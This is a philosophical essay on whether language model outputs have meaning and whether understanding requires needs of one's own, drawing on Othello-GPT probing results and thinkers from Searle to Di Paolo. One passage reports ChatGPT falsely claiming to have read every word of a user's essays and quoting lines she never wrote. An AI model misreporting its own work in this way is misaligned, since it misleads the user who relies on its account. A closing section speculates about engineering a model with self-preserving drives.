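The example is persuasive, but the waves have no intentions and have never been influenced by English text. A language model may also lack intentions, but English text has shaped all its weights. To find out which lack matters, we need a case that has the connection to English but not the intention. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe one in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* A page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which starts copying it. Nobody intended these copies,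 but the name on them still refers to Shakespeare. If that is right, a string of words can be meaningful without anyone having intended that particular string, as long as it comes from meaningful words in the right way.

### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the best-known argument that models trained only on text do not learn meaning. In its thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how each person replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

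The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can get by with something like "Great job!" Then a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions that people use them to convey. They conclude that the octopus cannot learn this relation because it has access only to the expressions.

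Current models give sensible advice about bears. They have trained on much of what people have written, including instructions for surviving bear attacks, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people chatting. A system can therefore do more with text alone than the bear example suggested. This doesn't refute the principle, because a system might give good advice without knowing what a bear is. The principle, like John Searle's earlier Chinese room argument, is about what a system can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that whether the system's words are about bears is a separate question. The octopus took the word "bear" from people who used it for bears, so the word may still be about bears when the octopus sends it back.

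### Hattiangadi and Schoubye's two premises

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what language models produce has no literal meaning. Their first premise is that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain kinds of intentions. Their second is that language models can't have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying animal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Sita thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, which would make her statement true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call what she said false. If so, her intention determined which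 word she used, even though her listeners had good reason to think she was using the other.

They add a case in which Sita knows that one of the two is stuck but has no idea which. It would be very odd for her to say flatly that a bat is stuck in the window. She can still report that someone else said so, because her words then mean whatever that person meant.

Pronouns raise the same difficulty even when no noun is ambiguous. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," the second sentence has at least four readings.

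| "She" | "her" | Situation that suits the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Maya | Maya is easy to spot in her red glasses |
| Sita | Sita | Sita has poor eyesight and can't see that far without glasses |
| Maya | Sita | Maya has borrowed Sita's glasses |
| Sita | Maya | Sita has borrowed Maya's glasses |

When a person says this, her intention determines which row she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a model without intentions produces it, nothing determines the row, so there is no fact about what the output says. The same goes for a word like "tall". A five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall is tall for his age but short for a human being, so the speaker has to have one comparison in mind.

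This covers only sentences that leave something open, so to reach all outputs, they argue that marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves. People could use the same ones in infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect an utterance with one set of conventions. If Sita says there is something in the boot, she may be talking about footwear, as a Canadian would, or the back of a car, as a British speaker might. Her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking, but only within limits, since in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car.

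This step is less convincing than the examples before it. It shows that something must link an utterance to a language, but not that the link must be the producer's intention. An automatic sign in a London station announcing a broken lift is in British English because of where it is and who set it up.

### Can a model have the right intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that a speaker have an implicit intention, which she may be unable to put into words. Sita has one if a thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that nothing in a language model plays this role.

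The first concerns tokens. The program that divides text into tokens chooses pieces by how often they occur, not by whether they mean something. Each piece then gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. "Bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the cricket bat. The same kind of network can also process images or proteins, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no way for it to register that it is dealing with language. Its training rewards it for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit intentions, they say, these are to predict the missing token.

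They also compare how Sita and a language model produce an answer. Asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita remembers facts about the subway and chooses words that express them. She might phrase the answer in several ways, all with the same meaning. A program that draws tokens at random chooses among continuations that may differ in meaning, so a model can give contradictory answers to the same question.

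The argument about vectors describes only the first step of the calculation. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the network then adjusts the numbers for each token to fit the tokens around it. Their example is "racket", which can mean a noise or a tennis bat. The network learns to push the word's vector one way near "serve" and "fault" and another way near "din" and "banging", because that improves its predictions. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that language models do separate the senses of a word like this. The argument from random sampling is also weak, since the randomness disappears when the program always takes the most likely token.

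In the rhyme experiments, the "rabbit" features that shaped Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet look like an inner state that leads to a choice of words, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for. They could answer that the state represents the word "rabbit" and not the animal. The second premise depends on that distinction, and showing that the model plans its words does not settle which of the two the state represents.

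### Why the outputs seem meaningful

If the outputs mean nothing, we need to explain how people use them successfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that readers supply the meaning. Suppose an ant's trail happens to spell out the sentence about the bat. Sita will read it effortlessly, as though a competent English speaker had written it, and think of an animal or a piece of equipment. If asked, she'll agree that the trail itself has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she adds "ersatz meaning". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the tendency to see a mind behind fluent text with seeing faces in clouds.

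Pretending can be useful. Someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because the answer is relevant only on that reading, and because that reading is more likely to teach her something. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, she has chosen the most useful way to read the output rather than discovered what it meant. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, similarly holds that human readers alone determine whether an output counts as correct, and that more capable models won't change this.

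The account explains why outputs look meaningful, but it does less to explain why they are so often right. Stone and Stojnić mention the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for children's camps on two particular days. It listed almost a dozen, all real, and Klein enrolled his children in one. Reading ant trails as English would not give anyone reliable information about camps. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the model's training made its outputs resemble what informed people write. But then the outputs differ from the ant's trail in an important way, since the model produced these words partly because of how people use them in English.

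### Borrowing a community's words

Mandelkern and Linzen build on this difference. They imagine Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Gödel actually proved. When Luke texts this claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Yet everything Luke believes about Peano, apart from trivia such as his name, fits Gödel better. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

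This view, called externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knows chemistry, people there have the same beliefs about their liquid as people on Earth have about water. Still, their word "water" refers to their liquid and ours refers to H₂O, because each word has its own history.

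Now suppose that a language model trains on the sentence that Luke read and then produces it. The words in its training text already had a history of referring to things. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't in itself prevent its words from referring to things. Whether they refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses those words. They think the model's ordinary use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved it.

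Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), go further and leave out the speaker's attitudes altogether. On one of their proposals, a system's word refers to the main source of the information the system received with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of men are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned with that name, a message giving another Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule that assigns one referent to each spelling, but it is weaker if the model uses context to keep different bearers of the name apart, as it does with the senses of "racket".

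Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that it makes intentions unnecessary. Kripke himself wrote that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others did. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to follow the community's usage, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it.

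The aardvark example shows that a new intention can break the chain, but not that every link needs an intention to hold. If a history teacher mumbles "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" in his sleep, he presumably produces a true sentence about the emperor, although he doesn't intend to use the name as others do.

### Inheritance, design and function

Lederman and Mahowald explain how new sentences could inherit meaning from old ones. A program that picks single words at random from human text copies meaningful words, but if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is as accidental as one written by the wind. A program that takes real sentences and swaps the names might instead produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program preserves the original sentence's structure.

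They argue that language models preserve something similar, which they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose language has the same sentences as English, but with wildly different meanings. They argue that if the community's text had the same statistical patterns as English text, a model would learn exactly the same weights from it, so the meaning can't have made any difference. But on Putnam's two planets, what goes on in the speakers' heads is also the same, and their words still refer to different liquids. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's thought experiment shows that a model's weights don't determine what its words mean, which an externalist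 already believes. It is also doubtful that such a language could exist, since the patterns in a text depend heavily on what people are writing about.

Others trace the meaning to the people who built the system. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a bank's automatic email to one of two customers called Samuel, a father and son who share an email account. Nobody at the bank has either of them in mind, but the name refers to one of them because of how the bank set up its system. A thermostat likewise displays a truth, the temperature, without intending anything. ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, and on this view its sentences are true or false because the designers succeeded.

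Designers' intentions explain the meaning of a thermostat's readings better than the meaning of a chatbot's replies. The makers of a thermostat decided what each number would stand for, but nobody at OpenAI decided what "those pieces" should refer to in a particular reply. Lederman and Mahowald add that two teams might build identical models, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat. It would be strange if the same output were meaningful from one model and meaningless from the other.

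The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains how things can have purposes without a designer. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts get reproduced, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function. Millikan thinks words get their functions in a similar way. People keep saying "water" because it has often enough directed hearers' thoughts to water, which benefits both speakers and hearers. In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod applies this account to language models, arguing that their outputs reproduce words from a working language, so the words keep their functions whether or not the models have thoughts.

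Millikan's account gives the most satisfying explanation of why history matters, because it identifies what the history has to contain. It also gives the needs of living things an indirect role. The word "water" would not have caught on among speakers who had no need to draw each other's attention to water. But the word can have meaning in a model's output even if the model has no such need, just as it can in a dictionary.

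### Do intentions fix what people's own words mean?

The replies so far exempt machines from the first premise. Stone and Stojnić argue that the premise is false even for people. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. Her answer is false and loses the point. It would have been true if her intention had made "rats" mean cats, and meaningless if her words had needed the right intention to mean anything.

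In another of their examples, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child, saying not to forget the test at four o'clock. If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse has misjudged what the doctor meant. But it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning.

Sita's mistake about the cricket bat can't show whether her intention or the word she retrieved from memory made her statement false, because both concerned the animal. In a slip of the tongue, the intention and the word differ, and the word determines whether the statement is true. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a speaker utters whichever word her language system selects, and that the word has its ordinary meaning. In Levelt's model of speaking, this selection is automatic. A language model's network can also select one sense of "bat" over another, and researchers can investigate whether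 it has done so.

Stone and Stojnić explain pronouns by rules of language too. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Thatcher is the only woman in the sentence, so the speaker can only have meant her. Hearers who were just working out the speaker's intention should have no trouble, yet people hear a mistake, as if "her" referred to Reagan. Stone and Stojnić take this as evidence of a rule that, when two clauses are parallel, an object pronoun in the second refers to the object of the first.

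This helps only partly with Sita and Maya. If the second sentence explains how Sita could see so far, "she" is Sita, and if it describes what Sita saw, "she" is Maya. The rules may determine who "she" is once the connection between the sentences is clear, but something else has to determine that connection. In a longer text, the next sentence often does. If the model goes on to write that everything beyond the garden was a blur without the glasses, "she" is Sita. An isolated output may have no single meaning, but that would only make it ambiguous, which is a much weaker claim than the one Hattiangadi and Schoubye make.

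### Naming something new

New names are harder to explain if all of a model's meaning comes from earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no text in the training data used it for him, so the name can't have inherited that reference.

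In a second task, a model draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts, and uses those names to describe it. Even the things it names are new, so nobody could have referred to the picture before the model made it.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could give a model's words their meaning, and find problems with each kind. Human feedback during training can't be essential, because they expect that models without it could also do the task. The designers may have built the model for something else. The user may have intended the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but the name would still seem to refer if a random process had generated the prompt. Relying on readers' interpretations would count too many things as meaningful. If frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and croaked only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the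 weather from it, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

On the standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If language models have intentions, the theory applies to them unchanged. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take the new names models introduce as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, in the undemanding sense that attributing these attitudes to them explains their behaviour well. By their definition, a model with these attitudes is an agent of a limited kind. They stress that it need not be conscious, and that on many views spiders and fish have such attitudes too.

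Stone and Stojnić reply that a name can acquire its reference without the right intention. Suppose a friend playing the same game tries to describe the politician Paul Barras, but mixes up the facts and gives Robespierre's life story. They say that "Marion Starlight" in the friend's text refers to Robespierre. This case is less clear than the slip in the quiz, because one could equally say that the friend made false statements about Barras. Luke's mistake about Peano would support that second reading.

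A file name in everyday software is a clearer example. When a coding system creates a file called "retry_rules" and later edits it, the name refers to that file because the operating system links the two, and that link holds without any intention. But "Marion Starlight" has no such link, and most of the clues also fit Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, who died with him. If the name refers to one of them and not the other, something in the model probably made the difference, such as a representation of Robespierre that was active before it produced the name. Finding one would show that the model had already selected a person. Whether to call that an intention depends on how strictly we define intention.

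### Which premise matters most

Stone and Stojnić reduce the dispute to three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, outputs need communicative intentions to be meaningful, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs are meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, in their later *Going Whole Hog* (2025), deny that chatbots lack intentions and credit ChatGPT with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, and for ordinary sentences they have the better case. The photocopied page, the quiz answer and the misdirected text are all meaningful, although nobody intended those words to mean what they mean on that occasion.

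The dispute is therefore mainly about Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise, which is much stronger as a claim about what speakers mean than about what sentences mean. Their second premise is decisive only when the history of the words leaves part of their meaning open, as with an isolated "she" or a newly invented name. Even then, an inner state of the model that falls short of an intention might determine the meaning.

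All this is compatible with Grice's account of speakers. If a model has no communicative intentions, its "I would like some water" is a meaningful English sentence, but nobody has asked for water. A sentence can also be false whatever its producer intended. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had sent. It replied that it was reading "every word", and it quoted lines she had never written. The reply was false, and that could be established without knowing whether ChatGPT had meant to deceive her.

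## Does understanding require needs of one's own?

A language model's output could be meaningful even if the model understood nothing, just as a dictionary contains thousands of meaningful sentences without understanding them. Whether a model does understand depends partly on what we think understanding requires.

Suppose a doctor and a language model read the same scan report, which describes a new 12-millimetre nodule in the lung of a 58-year-old smoker. Both conclude that it could be cancer and suggest a biopsy. Both can also compare the report with last year's and explain it in simpler words. If understanding the report means using its information correctly across tasks like these, both may understand it. But the doctor also grasps why the news matters. She has a body that can fall ill and people she is afraid of losing. On a more demanding view, the model can't understand the report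 because nothing is good or bad for it.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, described in the reading notes *Haugeland 1997*, a man who speaks English but no Chinese is in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for manipulating them. People outside send in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. He follows the instructions and sends out correct answers, so he seems to understand Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

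According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that includes the book and the symbols, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. Defenders say that his head would then contain two systems, and that questioning him in English reveals nothing about the one that handles Chinese. The reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the man's ignorance, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands.

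The systems reply is stronger or weaker depending on what Searle's book contains. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) compare the sceptical view of language models with the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, which such a table doesn't provide. But the book might instead contain instructions for keeping a record of who did what in a story and consulting it before each answer. The man would be just as ignorant, but the systems reply would be much more plausible. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that some accounts of understanding require a machine to have adequate internal models of the world. Searle's book is imaginary, but researchers can examine a real neural network to see whether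 it contains such a model.

### Reading and editing a network's board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip several discs, so a list of the moves so far doesn't directly show who holds which square.

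Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, written as lists such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, and each square was a separate token, so nothing indicated that C4 is next to B4. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

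To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that begin with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on test games that were not in its training data.

The researchers then tested whether the model represented the board internally. They trained a probe, a small second network, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At best, the probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe trained on an untrained network misclassified 26 per cent, so the probe wasn't just computing the board from information about the moves in the network's activity.

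Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, as with the planned rhymes that many models represented but didn't use. So Li and colleagues changed the model's activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. Then they compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't.

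| Positions | Average errors if the predictions had stayed the same | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

An error is either a legal move the model left out or an illegal one it included. The impossible positions are the stronger test, because memorised games could not contain the right moves for them. The model evidently uses a representation of the board to make its predictions.

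Because simpler, linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that the form is simple, but that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Since the players alternate, this label changes every turn, so a linear probe that looks for black and white does poorly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

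Othello-GPT had nothing to gain from the game. Li and colleagues trained it only to continue lists of moves, not to win. A system can therefore form an accurate model of a situation and use it without needing anything from that situation.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Othello has a small board and exact rules, and the researchers knew in advance the 64 facts to look for, one for each square, whereas no such list exists for lung cancer. Li and colleagues left open whether their findings would carry over to models trained on ordinary language. When they trained the model on about 110,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones, 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal. Othello-GPT can also only name a square, whereas a person who understands a position can count the discs or explain why a move is illegal.

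Some evidence suggests that larger models hold information that serves many tasks. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, mentions of it in several languages and photographs of it. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz consider having such concepts the most basic level of understanding. The next level is connecting concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and the highest is finding a principle that unifies many facts.

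They also stress that models still use crude shortcuts alongside these better mechanisms. A model might recommend a biopsy because it understands how lung cancer develops, or because "smoker" and "nodule" often appear near "biopsy" in medical texts. One correct answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would be to change the report so that the nodule has been unchanged for ten years, and see whether the recommendation changes for the right reason.

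Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), also rely on the Othello experiment. They conclude that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Representing the board accurately doesn't require a preference for either player to win.

### Dreyfus on bodies and relevance

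The doctor has to see which facts in a scan report are relevant before she can use them. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people can do this because they have bodies and needs.

He discusses a result by Satosi Watanabe, a pattern recognition researcher, that any two objects share as many properties as any other two. If every way of grouping a bottle, a canteen and a stone counts as a property, there are eight groups, including the empty one. The bottle and the canteen are together in two of them, the pair and the group of all three. The bottle and the stone are also together in two. The bottle is more like the canteen than the stone only if some properties count for more than others, as holding water does to a thirsty hiker.

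Watanabe concluded that people have values while machines have objectives. Dreyfus thought even talk of values made human concerns sound too much like entries in a list. A programmer can give a machine a list of objectives to check its progress against at set intervals, but a person's concerns influence what she notices all the time. Dreyfus made the same objection to programs in which an "emotion" could interrupt work on a problem, since human emotions also guide the work as it goes on.

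Dreyfus added that people often discover what they need only by getting it. They feel restless and try various things until one satisfies them. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before he met her, but afterwards he does, and much of his life looks different as a result. Nobody could have listed that need beforehand. Balleine's rats are a modest example of this, since they had to learn from experience what a food was worth to them.

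The body also supplies expectations. Dreyfus observed that if you reach for water and get milk by mistake, the first sip tastes of neither. You have to guess again, and you guess milk rather than petrol because you are in the middle of a meal. He thought people recognise almost everything this way, using a rough sense of the whole situation to interpret its parts.

Dreyfus's predictions about computers have fared badly. He wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a versatile machine that could type out speech, and that further progress was unlikely. Phones now do this routinely. But he was criticizing programs that apply explicit rules to separately defined facts. Language models instead represent each word in light of its context, somewhat as he said people perceive the parts of a situation. A model can also learn from text what people treat as relevant. Given the scan report, it will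 pick out the smoking and ignore the patient's postcode, although it has no health of its own to protect.

A defender of Dreyfus could answer that the model learned what is relevant from writers who had bodies and needs. That is probably true, but a model can use what it learned without having those needs. This should work least well when a need is so new that nobody has written about it, like that of the man who has just fallen in love. But even he can describe his situation to a model and may get sensible advice.

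### "Computers don't give a damn"

The philosopher John Haugeland made a related complaint in 1979, which Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* summarise in his words as "computers don't give a damn". In one of his examples, a friend had a pet rat that usually followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled out the trembling animal, and passers-by applauded.

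Different German words for "sheepish" suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was. Embarrassment requires a sense of self that matters to the person and that events can damage. A computer has no such sense, so he concluded that it couldn't understand stories like this one, or much of everyday conversation.

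Haugeland's claim has turned out to be wrong about what machines can do. A current language model will normally choose a German word for "bashful", and can explain why the others don't fit. His defenders therefore have to say that choosing the right word isn't the same as understanding the story.

Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, argues that care, together with the capacity to take responsibility, makes understanding possible. The opposing theories, which Lemelin calls additive, treat caring as something a person has in addition to an ability to understand. If Lemelin is right, a model that doesn't care can't have even a basic understanding of the rat story, however well it translates.

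The scan report illustrates the point about responsibility. If the doctor overlooks the nodule, she may have to face the patient's family, and she may read scans differently for the rest of her career. If the model overlooks it, it may produce an apology, but the mistake has no consequences for the model. This difference is real, but it is less obvious that it is a difference in how well they understand the report, since they could have overlooked the nodule for the same reason. And if no performance could count as evidence that something understands without caring, we need some other reason to believe that understanding requires care.

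### Boden's argument from needs

In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2018) argued that people care about things because they have needs, most of which they share, and that they accept particular goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, she concluded, so they have no real goals and can't care about anything. *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, a summary of the essay she based on the lecture, connects the argument with living creatures, which seek out resources to maintain their existence. In the essay itself, *Robot says*, Boden calls AI systems things "for which nothing matters".

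She concluded from this that people can't truly collaborate with AI systems, and that such systems are largely unsuitable where a relationship between persons is crucial. A hospital that accepted her argument might use a model to read scans but would want a doctor to tell patients the diagnosis.

A server needs electricity and cooling, so the claim that computers have no needs is literally false. Boden's argument is stronger if it is about how needs and goals are connected. A doctor works partly to support herself and to be useful to others, and she may neglect her work if she is hungry or lonely enough. But a model summarising a scan report does nothing to keep its server cool, and an overheating server doesn't change the model's goal.

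Besides survival, Boden mentioned the psychological needs that Abraham Maslow and other personality theorists identified, such as belonging and esteem. These needs help to explain why someone would go on hunger strike. But if every goal is evidence of some further need, the claim that goals depend on needs can't be disproved. It then has the same weakness as the exploratory drive that Hull's followers invented to explain monkeys' curiosity.

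Elsewhere Boden emphasized feeling, writing that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling", according to her *New York Times* obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). But a person can have needs without feelings. After his brain injury, LD still needed food and warmth, but he reported having no feelings.

The blog Conscious Entities objects that Boden never gives a convincing reason why machines couldn't have motives. She seems to rely largely on social life, but a child who grew up alone would presumably still want things. One of the blog's readers compared hunger to the way a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, returns to its charger when its battery runs low. Another replied that the robot is just a clever arrangement of switches and "wants" power only metaphorically. Neither reader identified what would turn this metaphorical wanting into the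 real thing.

### How a cell comes to have a stake

Researchers who take the enactive approach, which explains thinking by starting from how living things maintain themselves, try to identify this. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes the approach's main steps.

The first concerns how a cell makes itself. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce its parts, including its membrane. The membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. The neuroscientist Francisco Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called this circular process autopoiesis, or self-creation.

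In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed a tension in how a cell sustains itself. It needs matter and energy from outside to keep producing itself, so it would starve if it closed itself off completely. But it also has to remain distinct from its surroundings, and it would dissolve if it were completely open to them.

The cell therefore has to regulate what crosses its membrane, depending on its own state and on conditions outside. For example, many bacteria make more of the proteins that carry sugar in when they run short of it. Because a cell's existence depends on this regulation, things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. Sugar is good for a bacterium without anyone deciding that it is, unlike a thermostat's target temperature, which someone has to choose.

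This handles two cases that are difficult for simpler accounts of goals. The whirlpool in a draining bath depends on flowing water but doesn't regulate the flow. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room but doesn't depend on that temperature for its existence. By contrast, a cell regulates the exchanges that keep it in existence.

A bacterium has a stake in finding sugar, but hardly anyone would say that it understands what sugar is. Enactive theorists hold that the same kind of self-maintenance recurs at larger scales and gives rise to higher mental abilities, but this is harder to demonstrate than the chemistry of a membrane. Habib's police officer, who went more than a day without food and never asked for any, is a problem for this view. His cells were regulating themselves as usual, but he didn't seem to care whether he ate, so even in a human being, having a stake in something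 is apparently not enough for caring about it.

### Di Paolo's robot

Di Paolo leaves open the possibility that a machine could care. He told Quanta Magazine that it would need something organised like a real body, though it wouldn't need a human shape. Its parts would all have to depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside. These dependencies would also have to be precarious, so that the machine could fail to keep itself going.

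Di Paolo imagined a robot whose skills weaken unless it uses them. Using them can make it overheat, so it also has to manage its temperature and energy, which requires those same skills. According to Di Paolo, such a robot would not be indifferent to anything it did. If someone gave it a task, it might ask whether the task could wait until tomorrow. He said it couldn't merely parrot words, because it would care about their meaning.

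The essay contrasts this robot with today's chatbots. If a chatbot had the same organisation, its output would help maintain the model that produced it, and saying the wrong thing would damage that model. At present, what a chatbot says "has no bearing on what it is". For example, a model's weights don't change when it wrongly tells a patient with cancer that the scan is clear.

A model's words affect whether it survives, because a company will withdraw a model that keeps making such mistakes. This doesn't show that the model has a stake in what it says, just as throwing away a leaking kettle doesn't show that the kettle has a stake in holding water. In the model's case, the company is doing the maintenance.

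The robot thought experiment is more convincing for some words than others. A robot in constant danger of overheating might well have a use for the word "hot" that a chatbot lacks. It is harder to see how concern about its own temperature would help it understand a report about somebody else's lungs. People go from understanding their own needs to understanding other people's partly through affection and sympathy, and Di Paolo doesn't describe the robot as having either.

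### Motivation without a living body

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* accepts that intelligence needs motivation but denies that motivation needs a body. Ma and Narayanan define motivation as what sets goals and measures progress on them, so an agent must be able to rank some states above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking. Ma and Narayanan think the ranking has to come from grounding, which consistently ties symbols to things outside the system. Human ratings of a model's answers can provide this grounding, as can a digital environment that responds to what the agent does.

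They reply to theories that base intelligence on survival, including Varela and Maturana's theory and Damasio's theory that bodily feelings guide decisions. They argue that survival in a changing world is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". In their view, it requires intelligence because it is hard, and an equally hard goal in a rich enough digital environment would too. Their example is a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. A person carries out the steps it can't, such as transferring money, but all the ideas have to come from the model.

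The example supports Ma and Narayanan's claim about intelligence, because finding customers and dropping unprofitable work takes a good deal of it. They also say that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. But an enactive theorist would deny that survival is just another hard goal, because an animal that fails to survive can't try again, as the model can after missing its deadline. In a footnote, Ma and Narayanan assume that energy and computation are so plentiful that running the model costs essentially nothing. That assumption removes the scarcity that, on the enactive view, gives a living thing a stake in what happens to it.

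### Could engineers build needs?

It would be easy to make a language model's words affect whether it keeps running. Suppose the model has to pay for its server out of what it earns, and stops running when the money is gone. If there is a backup, someone could restart it later with nothing lost. The engineers could delete the backup, so that running out of money destroyed the weights for good. They could also borrow Keramati and Gutkin's formula and define the model's drive as its distance from a safe bank balance and a safe server temperature.

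The resulting system would have needs and a drive to meet them. Whether the system would care about its server is a further question.

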